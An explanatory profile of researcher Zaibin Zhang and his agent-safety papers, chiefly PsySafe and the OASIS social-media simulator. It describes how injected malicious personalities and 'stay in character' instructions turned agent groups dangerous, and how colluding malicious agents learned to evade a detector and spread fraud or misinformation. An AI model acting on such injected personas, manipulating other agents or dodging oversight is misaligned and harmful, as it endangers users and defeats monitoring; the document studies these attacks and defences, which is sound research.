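# Zaibin Zhang: research career and work on the safety of AI agents

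## Who is Zaibin Zhang, and how did Zhang come to work on agent safety?

Zaibin Zhang is an artificial intelligence researcher who studies agents, language models that carry out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. Zhang began in computer vision at Dalian University of Technology, in north-eastern China, and has also interned at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Zhang's safety work consists mainly of two papers from 2024. In *PsySafe*, Zaibin Zhang, Yongting Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave groups of agents malicious personalities and measured how often the groups then behaved dangerously. OASIS, with Ziyi Yang and Zaibin Zhang as joint first authors, is an open-source simulator of social media platforms with up to a million agents as users.

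Both papers concern what happens when many models interact, which safety researchers had studied much less than the behaviour of a single model. Language models are usually tested by examining a request and the model's answer. By 2023 developers were connecting several models to plan, write code and check each other's work. Zhang and colleagues argued in PsySafe that the usual tests do not apply directly to such groups, because each agent has a role and the conversation runs over many turns.

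### Agents, multi-agent systems and multimodal models

In Zhang's papers, an agent is a language model with a role, a memory and the ability to act over several steps. The role is normally given as instructions at the start of the model's input. The memory is a record of what has happened so far, which the model processes again before each action.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Guibin Zhang, Hejia Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Zaibin Zhang co-wrote, gives a more exact version by comparing two ways of training a language model by reward. In the older way, the model receives a prompt, produces one answer *a*, collects a reward *r(a)*, and the episode ends. In the newer way, the model is an agent that acts over a series of steps. At step *t* the world is in state *s_t*, of which the agent sees only part. The agent takes an action *a_t*, and the world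 moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both, written P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). Training aims to maximise the sum of the rewards over all the steps, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

The survey also divides an agent's possible actions into those that only produce text and those that bring in new information or change the environment, such as running a web search or moving through a simulated room. The second kind matters a great deal for safety, since a harmful step can alter the situation in which the agent takes all its later steps.

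A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages while working on a task or sharing an environment. One of the systems that Zhang and colleagues attacked in PsySafe, MetaGPT, resembles a small software firm, with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, each of them a language model with its own instructions. The survey's distinction between text and action is less clear in such systems because one agent's message becomes part of the next agent's input, so even an agent that can only write text can push the others towards harmful actions.

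A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images or other sensory data as input. It can also serve as an agent, which connects Zhang's background in vision to the later work. In *Think3D*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model receives several pictures of a scene, can call a tool that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, and chooses new viewpoints to look from before it answers.

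### From Dalian to Shanghai, and back

Little is publicly known about Zhang's career, and most of it comes from the author lines of papers. In 2023 Zhang was doing vision research at Dalian, including work on BEV-IO, a method for locating the objects around a car in three dimensions from camera images.

Two Dalian researchers, Huchuan Lu and Lijun Wang, co-wrote three of the main papers that followed, PsySafe, OASIS and Think3D. Both work in computer vision. Lu co-wrote a 2019 book on visual tracking, which means following an object through a video, and the two have published together on estimating depth from a single image and on picking out the main object in a video. Neither the papers nor Zhang's profile names Zhang's doctoral supervisor, though it may have been Lu or Wang.

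Zhang's Shanghai affiliation appears in 2024 in PsySafe, which lists the Shanghai AI Laboratory first and Dalian second, and gives Zhang's e-mail address at the laboratory. Yongting Zhang, the other joint first author, is affiliated with the Shanghai laboratory and the University of Science and Technology of China. Jing Shao, the corresponding author, and Yu Qiao, a co-author, are also at the laboratory. Like Zaibin Zhang, Shao and Qiao had worked on computer vision, and in 2021 they co-wrote INTERN, a technical report on training general-purpose vision models.

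PsySafe came out in January 2024, so the collaboration must have started in 2023. Zhang and colleagues ran most of the experiments on a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaves about seven months for the bulk of the work. Zhang therefore moved quickly from locating cars to attacking groups of language models, and the two lines of research may well have overlapped.

Among Zaibin Zhang's collaborators, Zhenfei Yin has the career that is easiest to trace, because Yin has published a full CV. Yin managed research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime from 2018 to 2022, then took a doctorate at the University of Sydney while working on agents as a fellow at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yin became a visiting fellow at the University of Oxford in April 2025 and a postdoctoral researcher there in March 2026. The CV lists six papers with Zhang between January 2024 and October 2025, and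 Yin is a corresponding author on four of them, including OASIS. Think3D is a seventh joint paper. Yin is not an author of PsySafe.

OASIS, which appeared in November 2024, has 22 authors, including Lu and Wang from the Dalian group, Shao and Qiao from the Shanghai group, and Guohao Li, the founder of CAMEL-AI, an open-source community for research on multi-agent systems. Li, Yin and Shao are the corresponding authors. Zhang's GitHub account, zhangzaibin, shows membership of CAMEL-AI's GitHub organisation. This is consistent with the work on OASIS, though such membership can mean anything from a regular position to a few code contributions.

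The reviewed version of the agent survey by Guibin Zhang and colleagues lists Zaibin Zhang under Dalian and the University of Oxford. Several co-authors give the Shanghai AI Laboratory as an affiliation, but Zaibin Zhang does not. The survey first appeared in September 2025 and the reviewed version came later, so the Oxford tie could have begun at any point around then. It is unclear from the survey whether the tie was a visit, a remote collaboration or a formal post. It seems likely that it came through two co-authors, Yin and Philip Torr, who advises Yin at Oxford.

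Think3D, published in January 2026, lists Zhang as one of three joint first authors, with Dalian as Zhang's only affiliation, and lists Yin's affiliation as Oxford. Zhang's GitHub account hosts the paper's software, SPAgent, and its project page, which names Dalian, Oxford and the University of California, San Diego as the institutions involved.

The closest thing to a self-description is a short text in English and Chinese on Zhang's GitHub profile, zhangzaibin. Zhang writes there of being a doctoral student at Dalian and an intern in Shanghai, and of researching text-based agents, multimodal agents and multi-agent systems. Zhang lists interests in "accelerating agent deployment, ensuring safety alignment, and simulating multi-agent systems". Safety alignment here means getting a model to act within human values and refuse harmful requests. The text is undated. It was still on the profile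 in November 2025, but Zhang could have written it a year or more earlier.

Neither the profile nor the papers give Zhang's earlier degrees, the year the doctorate began, or the dates of the Shanghai internship. It is also unclear whether Zhang has finished the doctorate, since the Dalian affiliation on Think3D could belong to a final-year student or a graduate who stayed on. The Think3D author line doesn't mention Shanghai, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the internship was over by January 2026.

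### Did the Shanghai post lead Zhang to safety?

Zhang probably came to agent safety by going to Shanghai as a computer vision student, joining a group that worked on the safety of language models, and taking up the group's subject. Zhang does not seem to have described this publicly, so this account is based on the papers, which support it fairly well.

PsySafe appeared in January 2024, the same month that a team of 36 released *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond*, a technical report that assessed multimodal models on trustworthiness, among other things. The report's full author list, given by project leader Yin, includes all six PsySafe authors with a Shanghai affiliation, Zaibin Zhang among them. It includes none of the three without one, two of whom are the Dalian vision researchers Lu and Wang. Two months later, five of the six Shanghai-affiliated authors, again including Zhang, co-wrote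 a ten-author paper on how well multimodal models align with human values. PsySafe therefore came from a group that was producing several safety papers at once.

Those people also continued to work on the subject in papers that Zaibin Zhang did not co-write. Yongting Zhang was joint first author of SPA-VL, a dataset for making vision-language models safer, in June 2024. In 2025, Shao and Yin co-wrote a paper on the risk of agents colluding in social systems, a topic close to those of PsySafe and OASIS.

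Zhang's own papers, meanwhile, moved to other subjects. The three from 2025 on Yin's list are the agent survey, a study of how reinforcement learning (training by reward) improves mathematical reasoning as models grow, and CoMAS, a method for improving agents with rewards drawn from their interactions with each other. The aim of all three is to make models or agents more capable. Guibin Zhang and colleagues place training for alignment with human values, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, outside the survey's scope. Think3D is about spatial reasoning. The safety papers thus fall in the one year in which Zhang's papers listed a Shanghai affiliation, which is roughly what one would expect if Zhang worked on safety because of the post there.

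Zhang may instead have become interested in agents or their safety first and sought out the Shanghai laboratory for that reason. In that case, the post would have given Zhang the means to do the work, but not the idea. The order of the papers doesn't show which came first, the interest or the post, because an internship and the research that comes out of it start at about the same time. A dated statement from Zhang or an early draft of PsySafe might settle the question.

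Timing is a further complication, because many vision researchers, including the Shanghai group, turned to language models in 2023, after ChatGPT. The papers that Shao and Yin wrote together up to 2022 are mostly about recognising and representing images. They turned to multimodal models in 2023, and by 2024 many of their papers were about trust, bias and safety. Zhang joined them when they were partway through the same change. Zhang would quite possibly have moved to language models in Dalian too, although a turn towards safety looks less likely there. Some of Zhang's Dalian colleagues studied adversarial attacks, which are small alterations to an image that mislead a vision model, but the department's vision papers from those years are overwhelmingly about tracking, segmentation and detection.

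Zhang also continued to work on vision. AD-H, a 2024 project that applies agents to driving, is pinned to the top of Zhang's GitHub profile, and Zhang was still publishing with Lu and Wang in 2026, on Think3D. Agents have been Zhang's consistent interest since 2024, whether they drive, argue on a simulated social network or look around a room. The profile lists agents first and names safety as one of three interests within that field, alongside getting agents into use faster. The Shanghai post probably explains why Zhang's first major paper on agents was about the harm they can do, but it explains much less about why Zhang kept working on agents after the papers stopped listing the Shanghai affiliation.

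## What did PsySafe test, and what did it find?

For PsySafe, Zhang and colleagues gave malicious personalities to agents in four existing multi-agent systems, recorded the agents' answers to a personality questionnaire and what they then did, and tried several defences. Under the strongest attack, most groups of agents produced something dangerous, even when the task was harmless. Groups in which every agent turned dangerous were less common, and the questionnaire answers predicted behaviour rather poorly. The paper appeared in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology, where it received an Outstanding Paper Award.

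### How trait injection works

Trait injection means adding a description of an immoral personality to the text that an agent processes. Zhang and colleagues took six dimensions of human morality proposed by psychologists and reversed each one to describe someone who harms others, cheats, betrays the group, flouts authority, has no respect for life or the body, and oppresses people. They added an instruction that presses the agent to stay in character and, for dangerous tasks, text that disguises the request's purpose.

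The description can enter through the user's message, through the standing instructions that give the agent its role, or, in the combined attack, through both. Any user can type a message, but changing the standing instructions normally requires access to the system itself. In *MASTER*, a later study of attacks on agent groups, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that methods like PsySafe's often need this access. Their objection applies to the combined attack, which produced most of PsySafe's highest danger rates. It applies less to the attack through the user's message alone, which led at least one agent to behave dangerously on 99.5% of harmless tasks in one system, AutoGen.

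PsySafe's full set has 859 tasks. 200 are harmless, split evenly between general instructions and coding. The other 659 are dangerous and fall into 13 categories, including malware (91 tasks) and legal opinions (30), where the harm is less obvious. To save money, Zhang and colleagues compared attacks, defences and underlying models on a subset of 60 harmless and 65 dangerous tasks, so each harmless task accounts for 1.7 percentage points of any result on the harmless tasks in that subset.

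The four systems differ in how the agents work together. In Camel, one agent makes the task more specific and two others, a "user" and an "assistant", carry it out in conversation. AutoGen has a planner and an assistant that take turns. MetaGPT is the simulated software firm described earlier, and AutoGPT has one agent that sets goals and another that plans and acts. Camel and AutoGen ran for three rounds and the other two for one, mostly on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

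### The questionnaire and the two danger rates

The psychological score comes from the Dirty Dozen, a 12-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure the "dark triad" of personality traits. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models distort their answers to such questionnaires, defines Machiavellianism as strategic manipulation for long-term gain, narcissism as grandiosity and a need for flattery, and psychopathy as impulsive, antisocial behaviour without empathy. In PsySafe the agent answers each item with "not me" (1 point), "describes me somewhat" (5) or "definitely me" (9). The total runs from 12 to 108 in steps of four.

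For behaviour, a judge labels each agent's reply as dangerous or safe. Let f_i(p, r) be 1 if agent i behaves dangerously on task p in round r, and 0 if it behaves safely. With |P| tasks in all, the two rates for round r are:

Joint danger rate = (number of tasks where f_i(p, r) = 1 for every agent i) ÷ |P|

Process danger rate = (number of tasks where f_i(p, r) = 1 for at least one agent i) ÷ |P|

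Zhang and colleagues define both rates round by round, but they report one process rate per experiment, which presumably counts a dangerous reply in any round. Here is a made-up case with two agents, four tasks and one round:

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | At least one dangerous | Both dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | no | no |
| 2 | dangerous | safe | yes | no |
| 3 | safe | dangerous | yes | no |
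| 4 | dangerous | dangerous | yes | yes |

The process danger rate is 3/4, or 75%, and the joint danger rate is 1/4, or 25%. Suppose both agents behave safely on every task in a second round. The joint rate for that round is 0%, but the process rate for the whole conversation is still 75%, because dangerous replies from the first round still count.

GPT-3.5 Turbo assessed the agents' behaviour, and in most experiments it also produced that behaviour. As a check, one person with a bachelor's degree assessed replies from the combined attack. The person was slightly stricter, with a first-round joint rate of 55.0% on harmless tasks against the model's 50.0%, and the process rates were identical. This offers only limited reassurance, because the comparison covers only overall rates, in which opposite errors can cancel out, and leaves out agents that had not been attacked or had been given a defence.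 Zhang and colleagues call for a specially trained evaluator.

### What the attack did to the four systems

On harmless tasks AutoGen's process danger rate rose from 2.0% to 100% under the combined attack. The other systems also became much more dangerous, though by different amounts:

| System | Process rate, harmless tasks: no attack / attack | Process rate, dangerous tasks: no attack / attack | First-round joint rate under attack: harmless / dangerous |
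|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 5.6% / 98.0% | 16.0% / 96.8% | 40.3% / 32.3% |
| AutoGen | 2.0% / 100% | 31.2% / 97.7% | 51.0% / 13.6% |
| MetaGPT | 0.0% / 57.0% | 14.7% / 80.8% | 2.1% / 33.4% |
| AutoGPT | 0.0% / 94.9% | 3.6% / 95.3% | 66.8% / 73.6% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute MetaGPT's lower rates to its agents' routine of reasoning before they act. However, they assessed only the explanatory documents from three of its five agents, leaving out the engineer and the tester, and this may account for part of the difference.

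AutoGen's joint rate was much higher on harmless tasks than on dangerous ones. The paper attributes this to the model's safety training, which an openly harmful request triggers but a request to build a website does not. The joint rate on harmless tasks fell over the three rounds, from 51.0% to 43.8% to 41.3%. Zhang and colleagues call this "self-reflection" and suggest that dangerous text builds up in the agents' memory until it triggers a refusal. In one example, the task was to build a platform where historians could share animations. The planner proposed a site with deceptive privacy protection, the assistant refused to help, and the other side of the conversation accepted the refusal.

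When the agents ran on Vicuna-13b, an open model, the joint rate on harmless tasks instead rose from 76.6% in the first round to 90.0% in the third. The decline in AutoGen may therefore be due more to GPT-3.5's safety training than to the agents working as a group.

It is also unclear how far dangerous behaviour spreads from one agent to another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 such tests in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, and took PsySafe's process rates of 98–100% to demonstrate that unattacked agents follow a compromised one. But a process rate of 100% requires only one dangerous agent per task. The combined attack also writes the personality into agents' standing instructions, so two agents can turn dangerous without either influencing the other. Camel is a cleaner test because its second and third agents never see the user's message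 directly. When the attack came only through that message, the process rate on harmless tasks was 94.9%, but the joint rate never rose above 2.6%. Dangerous behaviour may have spread to one of the other two agents, but it rarely spread to all three.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the attack one at a time, using AutoGen and the smaller task set. Without the personality description, the process rate on harmless tasks dropped from 100% to 3.3%. Without the instruction to stay in character, the process rate was still 85.0%, but the joint rate fell from 50.0% to 1.6% in the first round and was zero in later rounds. The description made individual agents dangerous, but getting all of them to behave dangerously together depended on firmly telling them to stay in character. PsySafe seems to measure obedience to a role at least as much as any change of character.

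Some comparisons between models support this reading. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's open model, the process rate on harmless tasks rose with size, from 35.0% to 63.3% to 93.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are riskier because they follow the dark traits better. On dangerous tasks, though, the rates were 67.7%, 90.8% and 64.6%, so the largest model was slightly safer than the smallest. Perhaps larger models are better at playing a role and also at recognising an openly harmful request.

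### Can a questionnaire warn of danger?

Agents that nobody had attacked scored about 26 to 37 on the questionnaire, and agents under the combined attack scored about 68 to 88. Zhang and colleagues argue that the score can therefore reveal a dangerous agent before it acts. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.41 between score and behaviour. They used the point-biserial coefficient, which suits a comparison between a numerical score and a yes-or-no outcome:

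r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(n₁n₀ / n²)

M₁ and M₀ are the average scores for dangerous and safe behaviour, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of dangerous and safe cases, and n is their total. The square of 0.41 is about 0.17, so the scores account for roughly a sixth of the variation in behaviour. The association is real, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether a particular agent is safe.

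The attack may also cause both the test score and the behavior. An agent that has just been told it is deceitful will probably describe itself as deceitful on the test and write deceitful plans. If the data mix attacked and unattacked agents, as they seem to, scores and behavior will correlate even if the score doesn't help predict behavior once we know whether an agent was attacked. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this explanation, since it links personality prompts directly to changes in how safely models behave.

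In some of PsySafe's results, agents' psychological test scores did not match their behaviour. An attack on AutoGen through the user's message alone raised the average score on dangerous tasks only from 31.1 to 32.1, but it raised the process rate from 31.2% to 76.9%. The same attack on MetaGPT raised the score on harmless tasks from 33.6 to 60.1, yet the process rate reached only 2.6%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 99 under the combined attack, close to the maximum, but its joint rate on harmless tasks was zero in all three rounds, although its process rate was 83.3%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agents with safe scores sometimes behave dangerously and describe psychological testing of agents as immature.

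Later research has mostly cast doubt on the questionnaire. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models give stable descriptions of their own traits, but that these do not consistently predict what the models do. To test whether this was because human personality terms fit language models badly, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a 100-item questionnaire on traits derived from models' own behaviour. The gap between self-description and behaviour remained for every trait except verbosity. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), also on 25 models, matched each statement closely to a practical scenario and still found that self-descriptions predicted behaviour poorly.

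These studies mostly concern models' ordinary traits, not a personality that someone has just injected, so they don't refute PsySafe outright. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier studies gave the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions, which may hide a connection between the two. In PsySafe, the agents seem to have answered the questionnaire with the injected personality still in their input. The score might therefore work as a crude detector of that attack, but relying on it would be risky for an agent that is dangerous for some other reason.

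It is also not known how the injected text produces the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with whether moral norms affect agents as they affect people. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) changes a model's internal features linked to the dark triad and reports that different kinds of antisocial behaviour have separable circuits, which would make a single "darkness" score too coarse. PsySafe sets personalities only through prompts. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compares this method with setting them inside the model, and concludes that a safety test using only one of the two is incomplete.

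### The doctor and the police officer

Zhang and colleagues first tried filters that screen the user's message. GPT-4 flagged 95.0% of the attacks that carried dangerous tasks but only 16.7% of those that carried harmless ones, and a modified attack got past it almost every time. Llama Guard, a model built for this kind of screening, flagged 49.2% and 1.6%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues then built two defences that work inside the group of agents, which they call "offline" and "online" in their code repository.

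The offline defence is a "doctor" agent. Each of the other agents takes the questionnaire before acting. If an agent scores too high, the doctor uses its answers to rewrite its standing instructions, replacing bad traits with good ones while keeping the job description. The agent then retakes the questionnaire, and the cycle repeats until it passes. On harmless tasks, this defence cut the process rate from 100% to 21.6% and the joint rate to zero in every round. On dangerous tasks, the process rate fell from 98.4% to 26.2%.

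These are the best defence results in the paper, but the procedure cannot have worked quite as described. The stated pass mark is a score below 20. Scores start at 12 and rise in steps of four, so an agent can pass only with 12 or 16, which means answering "not me" to at least eleven of the twelve items. Unattacked agents averaged about 26 to 37, so a typical one would fail. The treated agents averaged 44.2 on harmless tasks and 41.2 on dangerous ones, although treatment was supposed to continue until they scored below 20. PsySafe does not explain the discrepancy, but there may have been a limit on the number of rewrites, or the final scores may have come from a later test, after the agents had read the attack in the user's message.

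Even so, the rewriting was probably effective. The doctor changes only the standing instructions, and an attack through the user's message alone had produced a process rate of 100% on the same harmless tasks. If the attack in the user's message stayed in place, the new instructions must have helped the agents resist it.

The online defence is a "police" agent that joins the conversation, criticises dangerous replies and tries to correct them. It cut the third-round joint rate on harmless tasks from 45.0% to 15.0%, but the process rate stayed at 100%. A critic that speaks after the others cannot prevent the first dangerous reply, so the first-round joint rate fell only from 50.0% to 41.6%. This defence might be good enough when agents draft a plan that someone will review later, but it would be much less useful if the first dangerous step deleted files or sent money.

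Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the defended agents still did their harmless tasks well. This matters because a group that refused every request would have a danger rate of zero. The gap is common, as Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 tests they reviewed measure only safety.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

All the models tested in PsySafe date from 2023. Many later papers cite it only in passing. In *AgentSafe*, for instance, Mao, Meng and colleagues (2025) mention it as evidence that groups of agents are exposed to attack, then build a defence for private data and memory without testing PsySafe's method. *DialogGuard* (2025) and *From Thinker to Society* (2026) cite it for its psychological approach to groups of agents.

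MASTER comes closest to repeating PsySafe's tests on newer models. Zhu and colleagues adapted trait injection to use traits that suit the group's field of work, such as finance or health care, and tried it on eight models. By the eighth round, the attack succeeded 28.2% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 44.5% with DeepSeek-V3, 77.1% with GPT-4o and 99.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success rates thus varied widely between models, and newer models were not necessarily safer in 2025. The attack succeeded 91.2% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo, which had seemed fairly resistant in PsySafe, but the two studies' attacks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

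Trait injection may not fully account for those figures. In a separate comparison, Zhu and colleagues found that an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safety training, succeeded 92.2% of the time by the eighth round, against 96.4% for their tailored attack. The tailored attack made the agents cooperate more closely, with a coordination score of 87.2 against 51.2 for the ordinary jailbreak. In PsySafe's tests, however, an ordinary jailbreak produced no dangerous behaviour on harmless tasks.

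Li and colleagues describe BAD-ACTS, a 2025 benchmark that tests more directly whether a compromised agent can manipulate others into harmful actions. Across eight models, the compromised agent's success rate ranged from 3% to 53%. Larger models were often more vulnerable, which gives some support to PsySafe's claim about size.

The way a group is organised also affects how vulnerable it is to attack. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) tested several arrangements, and Li and colleagues report that on one set of coding tasks the attack success rate was 62.5% for a single agent and 83.7% for a group under central control. Li and colleagues also criticise overall success rates because they do not identify which agent failed. PsySafe's danger rates have the same weakness, because a process rate of 100% could mean either that the planner always goes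 wrong or that the agents take turns doing so.

The newer tests still differ greatly from ordinary use. Li and colleagues count nine benchmarks, including PsySafe, that focus mainly on multi-agent risks, and all nine run in closed test environments where the agents have a limited set of tools.

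## What is OASIS, and how has it been used to study risk?

Each agent in OASIS plays a social media user who receives a feed of posts and can comment, repost, like, follow someone or do nothing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built versions of OASIS that imitate X and Reddit.

Long before language models, researchers simulated crowds using agents that followed hand-written rules, such as passing on a rumour once enough neighbours had done so. Agents that use a language model can respond to what a post says, but most simulators with such agents had a thousand or fewer, and each served a single kind of study. Yang and colleagues wanted a simulator that could switch between platforms and approach the size of a real platform, because they expected some group behaviour to appear only in large crowds.

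The paper lists its two joint first authors in random order and describes what each did. Zhang worked on the recommendation system, the environment server, agent generation and the efficiency of large runs, and took part in the experiments on the spread of information, polarisation and misinformation. Yang designed the Reddit experiments. The CAMEL-AI community hosts the code, and OASIS's agents build on CAMEL, one of the four systems that Zhang and colleagues had attacked in PsySafe.

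### What happens in one time step

Before a run, OASIS stores each agent's name, self-description and, for agents modelled on real users, some earlier posts. The run then advances in time steps, each normally representing three minutes on the platform.

At each step, the time engine first selects the active agents at random, using 24 probabilities for each agent, one for every hour of the day. Agents that are not selected do nothing in that step, and OASIS makes no model call for them.

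An active agent receives posts from the recommendation system. In the X version, some come from accounts that the agent follows, with the most-liked posts first. The others come from strangers, and OASIS ranks them by a score:

Score = R × F × S

R is recency, which equals 1 for a new post and falls as the post ages. F is 1 for an author with fewer than a thousand followers and about 2 for one with a million. S is the similarity between the post and the agent's profile and recent posts, measured by a smaller language model trained on tweets. A famous author can therefore double a post's score, but a post unrelated to the agent's interests will still rank low.

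The Reddit version ignores personal interests and ranks posts by a "hot score", following a formula that Reddit has disclosed:

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u and d are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed date in 2005. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a popular post needs ten times as many net votes to get the same score as one posted 12.5 hours later.

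The agent module then combines the selected posts with the agent's self-description, its memory of earlier posts and actions, and a list of permitted actions, and sends them to the language model. The model returns a short reason followed by one or more actions. The paper lists 21 possible actions, though each experiment allowed only some of them. The current software package, *camel-oasis*, has 23.

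Finally, the environment server, a database of users, posts, comments and follows, records the result, so one agent's repost can appear in another agent's feed. Because thousands of agents may need the model at once, OASIS lets them send requests without waiting for one another, and a manager spreads the requests across the available graphics processors.

A million agents are feasible to simulate partly because most of them are idle. In the largest run, an ordinary agent had a 1% chance of acting in each step, so only about 10,000 were active at a time. Over 60 steps, the chance that an agent never acted was 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so more than half of the million users probably did nothing. Even so, the run occupied 24 high-end processors for up to a week. Some actions also need no model call, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues note in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*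 (2026). In the Reddit experiments, for example, a scripted user posted the material for discussion on a fixed schedule.

### How closely did OASIS match reality?

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Only two of the experiments had real or human data to compare with:

| Experiment | Number of agents | Time steps | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
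| Spread of 198 posts on X | 100 to 700 per post | 50 | Real spread of the same posts |
| Polarisation on X | 196 | 80 | The agents' own first answers |
| Advice in larger crowds on X | 196, 10,196 and 100,196 | 30 | Advice in the smallest crowd |
| Herd behaviour on Reddit | 3,600 | 40 | A 2013 experiment with people |
| False statements on Reddit | 100, 1,000 and 10,000 | 30 | Posts with a different first vote |
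| True and false news on X | About a million | 60 | The matching true stories |

The spread of posts is the best-supported result. For each post, Yang and colleagues compared the simulated and real curves over the first 150 minutes. The error, measured as the square root of the average squared gap between the curves divided by the real curve's final value, was about 30%. For a post that reached 200 people, the typical gap would be about 60 people. The simulation showed no clear bias in the number of people reached or the largest number at any one level of the repost tree, but its chains of reposts were too short. Yang and colleagues suggest that their simple recommendation system captures famous accounts broadcasting to many followers, but not the less prominent users who pass a post along.

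The test was also easier than it sounds. Yang and colleagues took the users from each post's record of reposts, so the agents represented people who had passed the post on. OASIS did not have to distinguish them from the much larger number of people who saw the post and ignored it.

Some parts of the design clearly helped. On a sample of 28 posts, most of the spreading stopped early without the recommendation system, and the simulation matched reality less well when every agent was always active. Chance also affected the results. Ten runs with a single post gave similar curves, but when 33 other posts were competing for attention, the curves diverged and only six of the ten stayed fairly close together.

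In the polarisation experiment, agents discussed whether Helen, a successful writer of popular westerns, should risk time and effort on a more ambitious novel. Their prompts gave them cautious views at the start. The agents gave their advice again every ten steps, and GPT-4o-mini compared it with their first answers. The advice became more extreme, especially when the agents ran on a version of the model without safety training. Yang and colleagues describe no comparison group that answered repeatedly without discussion, so it is hard to know how much of the shift came from the agents influencing one another.

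When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 other agents, the same 196 agents gave more varied advice about Helen, and a model rated their advice as more helpful. The rating rose again with 100,000 others. This is only weak evidence that larger simulations are more accurate, because real crowds don't necessarily give better advice as they grow.

The herd experiment can be compared with human behavior because it copied a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues, who gave comments on a website a random first vote and tracked how later users voted. Yang and colleagues used 116,932 real Reddit comments and gave each one a like, a dislike or no vote. After a first like, comments ended up with similar scores from agents and people. After a first dislike, agents tended to follow it, while people tended to correct it by voting the comment up. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents are more prone to herding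 than people, who are more critical.

They also tested herding on false statements, such as one that placed the Battle of France in Seattle. With 100 agents, the first vote made no visible difference. With 10,000, comments on the disliked posts expressed stronger disagreement, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the larger number of agents. But the small run produced only about 14 new comments per step, compared with 1,393 in the large one, so the same effect could easily have gone unnoticed there. The hot score may also have affected the result, because a post with a single dislike ranks below every post without votes and is likely to drop out of the feeds.

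The million-agent run compared four true news stories with four false ones. On every topic, the false story had more related posts throughout the run. This probably had more to do with sensational wording than with falsehood, because the false versions made more dramatic claims and ended in hashtags such as #EducationCrisis, while the true ones did neither. One of the "true" stories also reported record takings for a Marvel film called *Avengers: Forever*, although no such film had been released.

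Yang and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. Their recommendation system is much simpler than a real platform's, their user profiles are abstractions, and the agents cannot process images or video. They also warn that others could use such simulations to plan manipulation or misinformation campaigns. Yet they propose, as a future use, training models to be more influential, with other agents' reactions as the reward, which is close to the misuse they warn about.

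### Malicious agents that work together

The original OASIS gives agents no private way to plan together. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) added shared channels and a group memory so that malicious agents could follow their group's progress and learn from one another's experience. Yin and Shao, who co-led OASIS, are authors of this paper, but Zhang is not. Ren and colleagues gave some agents a harmful goal from the start and measured how the others reacted, whereas PsySafe had measured how often all the agents in a small group turned dangerous.

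Most runs had about a thousand agents, one in ten of them malicious, and used a small open model. The malicious agents either spread misinformation or committed fraud on a shopping site. The study mainly compared groups in which a leader assigned the tasks with leaderless groups whose members watched and imitated each other. The leaderless groups did more harm in both settings. Ren and colleagues attribute this to their more varied behavior, since agents under a leader came to behave alike. The result may depend on the leader's ability, since a more capable model might have led better.

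The number of malicious agents also affected the spread of misinformation. With the total amount of malicious activity held constant, a single malicious agent slightly reduced the spread, while more than ten increased it considerably.

Warning labels on every malicious post slowed the spread of misinformation and stopped the fraudsters' profits from growing, even though the agents changed their behaviour in response. This is more encouraging than Ren and colleagues' conclusion that traditional countermeasures fail because the agents adapt. However, the labels were always correct, which no real platform could manage. Ren and colleagues also tried banning agents that a GPT-4 detector flagged. The detector's accuracy fell from about 95% to 91% over the run, but a detector that flagged nobody would have started at 90%, because nine in ten agents were harmless. The share of malicious agents it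 caught is more informative, and that share fell as the remaining ones learned to blend in.

### Can the agents stand in for people?

The harm in these experiments consists of likes, reposts and purchases by other language models. The main question about OASIS is whether people would react the same way, and research findings from 2026 are mixed.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used OASIS to study how a platform could get people to engage with reliable news. Their simulation had 13,835 agents running on GPT-4o-mini, with feeds of 40 real tweets. Adding two news posts to each feed raised engagement with news from 0.03 to 0.23 actions per step, and adding four raised it to 0.36.

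Li and colleagues compared this result with an earlier field experiment on people using YouTube. For each, they divided the rise in news's share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed. The ratio in the simulation was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four, compared with 1.36 for people on YouTube. The match is encouraging, but the YouTube study measured which videos people watched, not what they liked or reposted, and the raw effects differed in size.

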